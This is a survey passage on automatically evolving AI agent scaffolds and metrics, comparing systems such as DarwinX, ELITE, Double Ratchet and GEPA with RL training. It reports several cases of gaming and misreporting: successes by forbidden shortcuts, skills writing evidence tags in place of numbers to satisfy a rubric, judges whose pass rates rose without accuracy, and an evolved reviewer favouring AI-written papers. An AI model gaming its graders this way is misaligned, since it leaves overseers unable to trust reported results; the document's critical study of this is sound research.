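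Ten rounds of search, starting from a scaffold with only a shell tool, raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's hand-built Codex scaffold scored 71.9%. This was one run of about 32 hours, with two attempts per task in each round. The same 89 tasks guided the search and determined the final score. The procedure also returns the best-scoring version from the search, so luck probably accounts for part of the 7.3-point gain. Nearly all of the gain came on medium-difficulty tasks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the evolved scaffold scored 53.3% and Codex scored 56.7%.

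Lin and colleagues then tested parts of the evolved scaffold one at a time in the starting scaffold. The evolved memory alone added 5.6 points, the tools 3.3 and the middleware 2.2, while the evolved system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. The three gains add up to more than the full scaffold gained, so the parts must overlap or interfere with each other. The results also suggest that a search confined to prompts would have missed most of the improvement.

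The finished scaffold's gains carried over to other models much better than to other tasks. It raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.1 to 10.1 points for models from three other families. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more bugs fixed out of 500, while using 12% fewer tokens.

### How the search chooses what survives

The DGM favours parents with high scores, but a high score says how well an agent solves bugs, and the search needs to know how good its descendants will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that the two often come apart. Its remedy is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The search adds up every test that any member of the clade has passed or failed. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, and $n_s$ and $n_f$ count an agent's successes and failures, an estimate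 of the descendant score is

$$\hat{D}(a) = \frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} n_s(b)}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \big(n_s(b) + n_f(b)\big)} .$$

Suppose the search has to choose between three agents. It has run each of them, and each of their children, on 20 tasks.

| Agent | Own result | Two children's combined result | Descendant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 40 | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 27 of 40 | 36 of 60 (60%) |
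| C | 10 of 20 (50%) | no children yet | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Ranking the three agents by their descendants' scores reverses the ranking by their own scores. A scores highest on the tasks, but its children do much worse. B's children outscore everything else in the table, even though B is the weakest of the three.

For each agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number from a Beta distribution centred close to the agent's descendant score, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there are fewer tests behind the score, which gives barely tested agents a chance. In the simplest version of the rule, B would be picked about 78% of the time, C about 21% and A about 1%. With the same three agents, the rule in *Darwin Gödel Machine* would instead pick C 57% of the time, A 28% and B 14%, because working children lower an agent's weight however good they are.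 In a real run, B's children would be candidates too, and with these numbers they would be picked even more often than B.

At each step, the system also chooses whether to run one more test on an existing agent or create a new one. It creates a new agent only when $N^{\alpha}$ is at least the number of agents in the archive, where $N$ is the number of test runs so far and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, an archive of 20 agents could grow only after 400 test runs. Promising agents get more test runs, whereas the DGM gives every new agent the same initial set of tests.

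The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a search that knew the true descendant score could imitate Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. In practice, a search has only an estimate of this score, and for a new agent the estimate is just the agent's own score. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the method found better agents than earlier self-improving systems, with less computation. The Mendel Gödel Machine uses the same rule to choose parents.

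A different weakness of ranking by average score is that it lets an agent trade one ability for another. A change that fixes five tasks and breaks four looks like progress. Dai, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, limit what a new scaffold may lose. Their system, built at Salesforce, runs each task several times and compares the child's success rate with its parent's. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change on task $t$. The child passes the basic test if

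$$\sum_t \Delta_t > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \max(0, -\Delta_t) \le \delta .$$

The changes in success rate across tasks must add up to a gain, and the losses alone must total less than a limit $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.5, a child that raises one task from 0/5 to 4/5 and lowers another from 5/5 to 4/5 passes, because it gains 0.6 overall and loses only 0.2. A child that raises three tasks from 0/5 to 5/5 and lowers one from 5/5 to 0/5 gains 2.0 overall but fails, because its losses total 1.0.

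*DarwinX* describes this as preserving what the parent could do, though the rule permits small losses. After the basic test, a language model reads the evidence and promotes or rejects the child. A promoted child must then pass repeat tests on tasks its ancestors could solve before it can influence the search. The archive also keeps rejected variants. The system tries to merge the edits of agents that solve different tasks, and accepts a merged agent only if it solves every task that any of its parents solved.

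Dai and colleagues evolved the scaffold of Monet, Salesforce's own agent, and tested it on four benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, GPT-5.5's score rose from 75.5% to 83.2%. Of the 88 tasks measured before and after, 36 improved, 43 stayed the same and 9 got worse. The evolved scaffold added seven skills, all of which make the agent state what a finished result must look like or check its output before it stops. Checking used more computation on six newly solved tasks, where the agent needed about four times as many tokens as before, but the number of steps barely changed on tasks it could already solve.

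TerminalWorld is a stricter test, with 94 tasks for the search and 41 held-out ones. With Claude Opus 4.8, the score on the subset of training tasks that guided the search rose from 50.5% to 100%. The number of held-out tasks solved rose from 25 (61.0%) to 28 (68.3%), which could easily be chance ($p = 0.45$). Four specialised agents solved between 24 and 27 of the held-out tasks, and the merged agent solved 28. This one-task lead is too small to show that merging helps, although Dai and colleagues see the results as evidence that it does.

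The largest gain by far was on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of tasks in ten web applications. The search used 300 artificial tasks with a language model as judge, and the final test used 1,260 real tasks with automatic checks. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, after an audit that counted successes by forbidden shortcuts as failures. The figures before the audit were 53.0% and 94.4%, according to the short summary of *DarwinX*. Monet began as a coding agent that was new to browsers, and it started far behind Browser Use, an existing browser scaffold that scored 86.1% with the same model. It finished about 7 points ahead, although nobody audited Browser Use's score in the same way. Merging contributed nothing, because the system rejected every merged agent in this run.

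For the fourth benchmark, Dai and colleagues ran the scaffold evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 unchanged on SWE-bench Verified with Opus 4.8. It solved 84.2% of the issues, compared with 80.8% for a strong reference scaffold, so it is competitive on new work. But because the reference isn't the unevolved version of Monet, the 3.4-point difference doesn't measure how much evolution contributed.

The summary gives an average gain of about 17 points across the four benchmarks. Most of that comes from WebArena-Infinity, and the average gain on the other three is about 6 points.

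### Searching while the agent is at work

All these systems finish the search before using the result, so if the work changes later, the scaffold may not suit the new tasks. *TTHE* (Test-Time Harness Evolution; Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continues the search during use. The agent receives a batch of tasks without answers. Editing agents read the traces of its attempts and write a population of alternative scaffolds. A judge then uses the traces and other signs from running the code to pick one scaffold, which supplies the answers for that batch and becomes the starting point for the next.

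The solver, the editors and the judge all use the same frozen model, each with its own scaffold. Nie and colleagues report improvements over fixed scaffolds on six benchmarks, including database queries, competitive programming and software repair. They say a central difficulty is getting reliable signals from the judge. A database query can run without an error and return believable rows while answering the wrong question, and a judge that uses the same model as the solver may make the same mistake. A bad choice then affects later batches, because each search starts from the scaffold the last one selected. Testing before release also covers less than usual, because the tested scaffold will have been replaced a few batches later.

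### The reported gains side by side

The table compares evolved scaffolds with the starting scaffold, or the best hand-built one, on the same model. All the figures are self-reported. They come from different tasks and starting points, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Only independent tests could show how much of each gain holds up.

| System | What the search edits | How it selects | Model | Authors' reported gain |
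|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta-agent | Score, with a penalty for having many children | As in the DGM's Polyglot run | Polyglot: 8.4% to 26.7% |
| Meta-Harness | Code for prompts, retrieval and memory | The editor may build on any earlier scaffold | GPT-OSS-120B | Text classification: 40.9% (best hand-built) to 48.6% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Results of the whole clade | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot: 50.8% to 93.3% |
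| Agentic Harness Engineering | Seven kinds of scaffold file | Reverts edits whose predictions fail, returns the top scorer | GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2: 69.7% to 77.0% |
| DarwinX | Prompts, skills, tools and control code | Overall gain with a limit on losses | GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 75.5% to 83.2%; WebArena-Infinity: 43.5% to 93.0% |
| DarwinX | Prompts, skills, tools and control code | Overall gain with a limit on losses | Claude Opus 4.8 | TerminalWorld: 61.0% to 68.3% |

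## What human judgement the loop still needs

The searches described so far score agents automatically instead of asking people to compare them, but people still decide what the search is for and what counts as success. These decisions are easy to check in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, because Zhang and colleagues published its prompts and settings.

### Where people entered the Darwin Gödel Machine run

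| Input | What people contributed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The choice to improve coding, and to treat a coding benchmark as a sign of the ability to self-improve | Before the run |
| Tasks and tests | Bug reports, fixes and tests from open-source Python projects | Before the benchmark existed |
| Screening | Removal of tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests | 2024 |
| First agent | Two tools, a prompt and a control loop | Before the run |
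| Search rules | The archive, the formula for choosing parents, the stages of testing and the instructions for diagnosing failures | Before the run |
| Frozen models | The preference comparisons behind their RLHF | During the models' training |
| Monitoring | Inspection of logs and code changes | While the system ran and afterwards |

The last row means that people did look at the edits. They did not score them or choose which agents would have descendants.

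The tests are probably the largest human contribution. Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug and the code change that fixed it, and the project's developers wrote the tests that came with the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of these tests fail before the fix and pass after it, while others pass both before and after. A new patch must pass both kinds, so it has to fix the bug without breaking anything else the tests cover.

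Many of these tests are poor graders because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. In one task, the bug report says that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores an argument called `copy`. The test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on in a discussion the agent can't see, so an agent that fixes the bug sensibly will fail. In an evolutionary search, a task like this doesn't reward better work, and almost the only way to pass it is to have the wording in the scaffold already.

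OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each task. They rated problems from 0 to 3, and a single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The best open-source scaffold with GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

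The screening focused on tests that were too strict. Reviewers could mention easily gamed tests in a free-form comment but had no separate rating for them. This focus was reasonable because the benchmark seemed to underestimate models. But a search that selects by score is more vulnerable to lax tests that let broken patches pass.

People also wrote design advice into the instructions for o1, the model that proposed each edit. The instructions warn against workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool, on the grounds that it already picks tools well. They also forbid `while True` loops, which could leave an agent stuck. This advice reflects an engineer's opinions about how to design a good agent, and it influenced every edit in the run.

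### Feedback on each agent and judgement fixed in advance

A simple way to separate the two is to write the human work behind a search as

$$H = F + cN,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents the search produces, $c$ is the human work needed to judge each one, and $F$ is the work people do in advance. Automatic scoring reduces $c$ to zero. It does nothing to $F$.

In the SWE-bench run, 41 agents could still edit code, and each attempted at least 60 tasks, so there were at least 2,460 verdicts that no person had to give. But the screening alone took 5,097 human reviews (1,699 × 3), not counting writing the tests. For a single run, the work done in advance is on the same scale as the feedback it replaced.

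Reusing a benchmark saves human work. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and several other systems have used SWE-bench Verified since then without anyone having to screen the tasks again. But a new kind of work needs a new $F$, and an existing $F$ doesn't change in response to what a search finds. If an agent in generation 30 starts behaving badly in a way the tests don't cover, the score won't reflect it until somebody adds a test.

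### Why coding suits the method

In software, much of $F$ already exists, because developers write tests as part of their normal work. A computer can run those tests thousands of times. Researchers can check the tests by running them on the code before and after a known fix.

Elsewhere, someone has to build an equivalent. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) gives the scoring rules for several tasks used with hyperagents, the agents that also rewrite their own editor. For a simulated walking robot, the score is

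$$\exp\!\big[-4\,(v_x - v_x^*)^2\big],$$

where $v_x$ is the robot's forward speed and $v_x^*$ is the speed it was told to reach. A perfect match scores 1, and an error of 0.5 scores 0.37. A program computes this easily, but a person decided that speed was what mattered and how heavily to penalise an error. For grading mathematical proofs, the score depends on matching an expert's grade. The human verdicts are stored in the dataset, so the search can reuse them, but only for proofs that experts have already graded.

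Building and checking a grader for business tasks can take a lot of work. Each task in the benchmark *GDPevo* (2026) has 6 to 10 yes-or-no scoring points, which must cover at least four distinct business outcomes. To check a grader, the builders change one outcome in an answer and confirm that only the matching point changes. They warn that even a perfectly reproducible grader can produce a meaningless score.

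When no such grader exists, a language model often serves as the judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a self-play study in which a judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy on hidden answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three also accepted many of the wrong answers.

### Evolving the metric from ten examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to produce the missing grader automatically. (The first author is not the Zhang of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper.) Their system, Double Ratchet, alternates between evolving a metric and evolving an agent's skills, which are written guides that the scaffold adds to the prompt. It leaves the rest of the scaffold unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7 fills every role inside the loop.

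The metric combines small detectors that each check for one kind of fault, such as code that crashes, a database query without a needed grouping clause, or a claim without a citation. Most detectors are ordinary programs, but some ask a language model a narrow question. An answer passes if the combined detectors find no fault, so it may still have faults they don't check for.

The search starts from 9 to 11 hand-written detectors, a fixed list of fault types and ten reference items. A teacher model compares answers with the references to produce pass or fail labels, five of each. One round of the metric search then goes as follows:

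1. The system looks for labelled failures that the current metric passed, and for unlabelled answers on which the detectors disagree or have no opinion.
2. It groups these cases by fault type, and a language model writes a new detector for each recurring group. A detector gets in only if it fires on at least half of its group and stays silent on answers known to be good. If its evidence comes only from unlabelled answers, it runs on probation first.
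3. The system tries new combinations of detectors and keeps the best one.
4. It retires detectors that contribute nothing.
5. It measures the metric's agreement with a locked set of held-out tasks. The result doesn't feed back into the metric.

In the third step, the best combination $e$ is the one with the highest value of

$$S(e) = A_{\text{dev}}(e)\cdot A_{\text{train}}(e)^{w} - \lambda\, C(e).$$

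Here $A_{\text{dev}}$ is the share of the ten labels that the combination matches, and $A_{\text{train}}$ is its agreement with the majority of detectors on unlabelled answers. $C$ is the combination's size, and $w$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Including $A_{\text{train}}$ is meant to stop the search from memorising the ten labelled examples. With $w = 1$ and a negligible size penalty, a combination that matches nine labels and 80% of the majority verdicts scores 0.72, while one that matches all ten labels but only 60% of the majority verdicts scores 0.60.

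The evolved metric then grades the agent's practice attempts, and new skills are built from the failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the resulting improvement with what the same skill search achieved when guided by the true tests. Double Ratchet achieved 106% of that improvement on Python exercises and 110% on database queries. For report writing, where no true test exists, it achieved 88% of the improvement obtained with the best available rubric. With three runs per task and only 40 to 48 held-out tasks, the margins above 100% are within noise. All three percentages use each run's best round on the held-out tasks, which inflates both methods' results.

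For the report task, a stronger model that took no part in the search, Claude Opus 4.8, did an additional audit. It compared each final report with one from before the search, in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The first skill searches had raised the rubric score by 0.26, but Opus preferred the old reports in 88% of decided pairs. The rubric counted evidence tags, and the skills had led the agent to write a tag in place of the number that the tag was supposed to support.

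The researchers added a detector for tags without numbers and rewrote the feedback hints. The share of such tags fell from about 30% to 1%, but the judge still preferred the old reports because it counted the required tag format as a mistake. After the researchers explained the format in the judge's instructions, the evolved reports won 77% of decided pairs, compared with 51.5% for the reports from before the repair under the same instructions.

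### Improving an agent without scoring it

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes benchmark scores from the search altogether. Its system, ELITE ("Explore-then-Integrate"), relies on scaffold edits being programs, which a language model can read and assess without running them on any tasks.

In each of ten generations, a language model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. Each proposal names a limitation in the code, a mechanism to fix it and criteria for when the work is complete. The agent implements the seven proposals separately, starting each time from the same parent. Fixed scripts discard any child that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or changes files outside the permitted area. The agent then reads summaries of the surviving children, picks one to three to study closely, and writes a new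 version of the parent that combines their compatible features. This version must pass stricter checks, including a trial of the main control loop. If it fails, the parent continues to the next generation.

In one generation, one child reported a command's exit status, the number that indicates whether the command succeeded, but timed out on very long output. Another child handled long output but didn't report the status. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct status. A search that picks only one child would have lost one of these features, at least for that generation.

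The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), using the same starting scaffold and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two systems used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. ELITE never saw those scores. The results are means over three runs, with 50 tasks each for SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot:

| System | Task attempts used in the search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
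|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 810 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 800 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 0 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the other systems on the tasks they had used for selection, and it outscored them on the two benchmarks that none of the systems had used. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, it fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against 50.0% for the DGM and 48.3% for the HGM, but again led on the other two benchmarks. Ren, Rong and colleagues note that they did not give the systems equal computing budgets, so the time and cost figures hold only for these settings.

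Much of the gain on SWE-bench Pro seems to have been easy to find. In the run that the researchers examined closely, the starting agent scored 60.0%, and six of the seven children in the first successful generation scored between 76.7% and 83.3% after a single edit each. The starting scaffold probably had a weakness that many different edits could fix. The first combined version scored 81.7%, and later generations added only 5 points. But a single run from a better starting point, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, still improved from 71.7% to 83.3%, or seven more tasks out of 60.

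### Whether the judgement has gone or only moved

Arguably, both methods only move the need for human judgement elsewhere, without reducing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues largely accept this for evolved metrics. They write that evolution "expands coverage; it never creates ground truth", and claim only that a small amount of human judgement can go further. Much of the result still depended on the hand-written part. On the report task, a nearly optimal combination of the starting detectors was available before the search began. The audit also worked only because people stepped in twice after seeing the results, first to add a detector and then to correct the judge.

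A control experiment raises a more serious doubt. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tie the metric to the ten labels, the metric for reports became useless, passing 94% to 100% of practice attempts, yet the agent's skills improved about as much as before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that practice alone improves the skills, and that a valid metric matters for other uses, such as deciding which outputs to release. That is plausible, but it means the figures of 88% to 110% are weak evidence of the evolved metric's quality.

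The metric also works best when a program can easily detect the faults. On database queries, it agreed with the true results 85% of the time while most failures were queries that didn't compile. Agreement dropped to 50% after a better prompt eliminated most of those failures and left queries that ran normally but returned wrong values.

Other systems update the grader along with the agent. *DUET* (2026) revises both after each batch of tasks, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) replaces its evaluators at intervals. In the Red Queen experiments, a paper reviewer evolved under a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The system then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted, which produced a reviewer that was harsh on AI-written text but less accurate overall. The system still relies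 on human judgement, since it checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* points out that the panel scoring the system's evolved proof writer included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the proof writer lost its apparent lead over a version engineered by people, scoring 4.03 against 4.08.

The objection applies less to ELITE, because its search uses no reference answers. Human advice partly replaces them. The instructions tell the agent to prefer a few features that reinforce each other and to avoid piling up repeated passes over a task. Without the validity checks, which people also wrote, the average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. The rest of the judgement comes from the model, which has learned from human code what a good tool looks like. That may work less well in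 fields where the model has seen fewer good examples, and Ren, Rong and colleagues tested only coding.

Benchmark scores still provide information that reading the code does not. In one run, the researchers scored all seven children in each generation on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. The final agent reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 6 points above ELITE, though it did worse on the other two benchmarks. ELITE also cannot detect when an update makes the agent worse. This happened twice in the run the researchers examined, and they found out only by running the benchmark afterwards.

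## How scaffold evolution compares with training the model on feedback

Scaffold evolution and RLHF both use feedback to improve an agent, but no published study seems to test one directly against the other. Existing controlled comparisons test evolved prompts or scaffolds against RL on automatic rewards. They show how well each method learns from an automatic score, but not whether such a score can replace people's preferences.

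A few studies come closer to a comparison with RLHF. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024) searched for good prompts for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and reports that strong ones such as Mistral 7B could then outperform models tuned with RLHF or on example answers. But the two approaches were not given equal data, human effort or computing power. *Align-Pro* (2025) develops a theory of how prompt optimisation relates to RLHF, but the win rates it reports are against a baseline without fine-tuning. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) improved the answers of chat models, including GPT-4, by rewriting users' prompts. Those models had already been trained on human feedback, so the gain came on top of that training.

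### How GEPA evolves a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison with RL. Its method, also called GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), edits only the prompts, not the tools, control code or weights. It can handle systems with several prompts, such as a question-answering system with one prompt for writing search queries and another for summarising the documents found.

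GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts. One round goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and chooses one of its prompts to change.
2. It runs the system on three training tasks. It records the reasoning, tool calls and outputs, along with the score and any explanation from the evaluator, such as a compiler error.
3. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and rewrites the prompt.
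4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks and discards it if the average score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation tasks.

One prompt in the experiments told the model to write a second search query after a first search had found part of the answer. The original prompt was a single sentence that named the inputs and the output. The evolved version is about a page long and explains that the second query should look for what the first search missed. In its example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second query should name the region.

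The rule for picking a candidate in step 1 looks at individual tasks instead of the average. A candidate stays eligible only if it has the best score, or ties for it, on at least one validation task. GEPA then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose the pool contains four candidates:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
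|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

C has the second-highest average but isn't the best on any task, so GEPA discards it. D ties with A on task 1, but GEPA discards it too because A dominates it. That leaves A, which leads on three tasks, and B, which leads on one. GEPA picks between them in proportion to those counts, so A has a 75% chance and B 25%. B has the lowest average of the four, but it can solve task 4, and a later edit might combine that ability with A's strengths.

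With this rule, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score on four tasks by 12.4 points. The gain was 6.1 points when GEPA instead always edited the candidate with the highest average score.

### The comparison with GRPO

The rival method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a widely used form of RL on automatic rewards. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

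$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the text of the others less likely. If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 12 fail, every $A_i$ is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the model learns nothing from them.

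Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B in the current version of the paper:

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
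| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and led by about 6 points on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, and GEPA's average lead on the other four is 0.7 points. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME, a difference of 9 out of 150 answers (30 problems, five attempts each).

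According to the paper's abstract, GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used before finding its best prompt. Over its whole budget, GEPA used about 6 times fewer on average. A rollout here is one run of the system plus its scoring, so neither ratio includes the computation for the model calls that diagnose failures and rewrite prompts, or for GRPO's weight updates.

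GRPO gained only 1 point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, so a stronger training run might have narrowed the gap. The researchers used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and tried several settings by hand. They also trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA probably doesn't explain it, at least on that task.

The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback named the documents the system had failed to find, whereas GRPO learned from a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that comparisons like this one mix up which behaviours a method can produce, how efficiently it finds them and how much information its feedback contains. It also cites a study in which GRPO beat a simpler prompt search on some tasks. The results in *GEPA* are good evidence that a prompt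 search with detailed feedback can beat a modest GRPO run, but weaker evidence that changing prompts is better than changing weights.

GEPA also needs a reasonable budget, because it uses most of its rollouts to score candidates on validation tasks. With the 300 validation questions used for HotpotQA, scoring the original prompt alone takes 300 rollouts. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that 15 of 21 GEPA runs (71%) returned the original prompt unchanged with 250 calls, compared with 5% with 1,000 calls.

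### Why text feedback can need fewer rollouts

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome is predictable. If an agent fails 95% of the time, the average result carries about 0.29 bits. Training with GRPO takes many such results to identify which of the thousands of words in each attempt affected the outcome. An error message may identify the fault after one failure, even when every attempt in the group has failed.

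The model that reads the feedback also uses its own knowledge to interpret it. If it reads that the search missed a page about the wider region, it can infer a general rule about second searches and write it down, so the next rollout follows a different strategy. By contrast, a single GRPO update changes the model's behaviour only slightly, because large steps can make training unstable.

This works only if the model understands the failure and can express the remedy as an instruction. That limit may explain the result on AIME, where "check your algebra" is unlikely to help a model that can't find the right approach. Even detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a large gain. On IFBench, the evaluator listed the instructions that each answer had broken, but GEPA gained only 1.7 points over the starting prompt. The test used kinds of instruction absent from the training data, so lessons about particular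 instructions were less useful.

Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can also read written explanations from human graders. In RLHF, a comparison records which answer a person preferred, but in a written explanation the person can also say why. Scaffold evolution might therefore learn more from each hour of human work, though the GEPA experiments don't test this.

### What weight training can add

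A scaffold can give a model a calculator, a search tool or a second attempt, but it can't improve the reasoning the model still has to do itself. *HarnessX* (2026) calls this limit the scaffolding ceiling, and its results suggest that the limit depends on the task. With evolved scaffolds, the small model Qwen3.5-9B went from 53.0% to 97.0% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, which put it level with much stronger models. On GAIA, which requires research with several tools, it went from 20.3% to 37.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.8% before any scaffold evolution.

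Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes a similar pattern in legal work. With the evolved scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro met 80.1% of the grading criteria on 100 held-out tasks, up from 63.4%. The biggest single improvement during the search came from code that put finished documents where the grader would look for them. Progress then levelled off. On one tax task, the agent kept missing about 30 of 107 criteria, mostly because its calculations lacked depth and its citations were imprecise. Hugging Face thinks better prompts might recover some of these points, but that the model itself eventually has to do the legal work.

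A plateau can also mean that the search has stalled. In *HarnessX*, GPT-5.4's score on GAIA did not improve when the search had to find a single scaffold for all questions. When the search could keep several scaffolds and send each question to the most suitable one, the score rose from 73.8% to 87.4% with the same weights.

Training the weights can improve skills that are hard to put into instructions, such as judging when a search has turned up enough evidence. It also changes the model's default behaviour everywhere. If RLHF makes a model more honest about uncertainty, that tendency can show up in chat, in coding agents and in scaffolds written later, whereas an instruction to be honest about uncertainty works only in the scaffolds that contain it. But training for one purpose can also damage behaviour elsewhere.

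Scaffolds have an advantage when people replace the model. Weight training changes only the model being trained, but developers can try an existing scaffold on a new model. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. The gains don't always transfer, though. A scaffold from Hugging Face's search raised another DeepSeek model's score by 14.4 points but Nemotron-3 Ultra's by only 0.4. Its code fixed Nemotron's faulty tool calls, but its prompts, which suited DeepSeek, made Nemotron worse at tasks it could already do.

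### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

*HarnessX* also combines the two methods. It uses each of the agent's attempts both as evidence for the scaffold's editor and as training data for GRPO. Here, GRPO compares groups of attempts at the same task under different versions of the scaffold. If a new version leads to success where older ones failed, training makes the model more likely to do what it did under the new version. The weight updates reuse attempts from the scaffold search, so they need extra training time but no extra rollouts.

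The peak scores for Qwen3.5-9B show what each part added:

| What changed | GAIA | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3% | 36.0% |
| Scaffold only | 37.4% | 49.0% |
| Scaffold and weights | 41.7% | 54.0% |

Scaffold evolution raised peak scores by 17.1 points on GAIA and 13.0 on WebShop, and adding weight training raised them by another 4.3 and 5.0. These gains don't establish how much scaffolds matter relative to weights, because *HarnessX* gives no result for weight training alone, which might have achieved some of the same improvements. Final scores were lower, and the gain from adding weight training shrank to 3.4 points on GAIA and 4.0 on WebShop, which is three or four tasks on benchmarks of about 100 each. The reported scores are also for tasks the system trained on, so some of the gain may be specific to them.

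*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, the July 2026 paper in which one model both solves tasks and edits its scaffold, includes an experiment that isolates the effect of updating the weights. The problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Qwen3-8B wrote programs to search for good placements and could also repair the program that checked them, which at first accepted points outside the triangle. With frozen weights, the best valid score levelled off at 0.0219. When GRPO also updated the weights, the best valid score reached 0.0361, about 65% higher.

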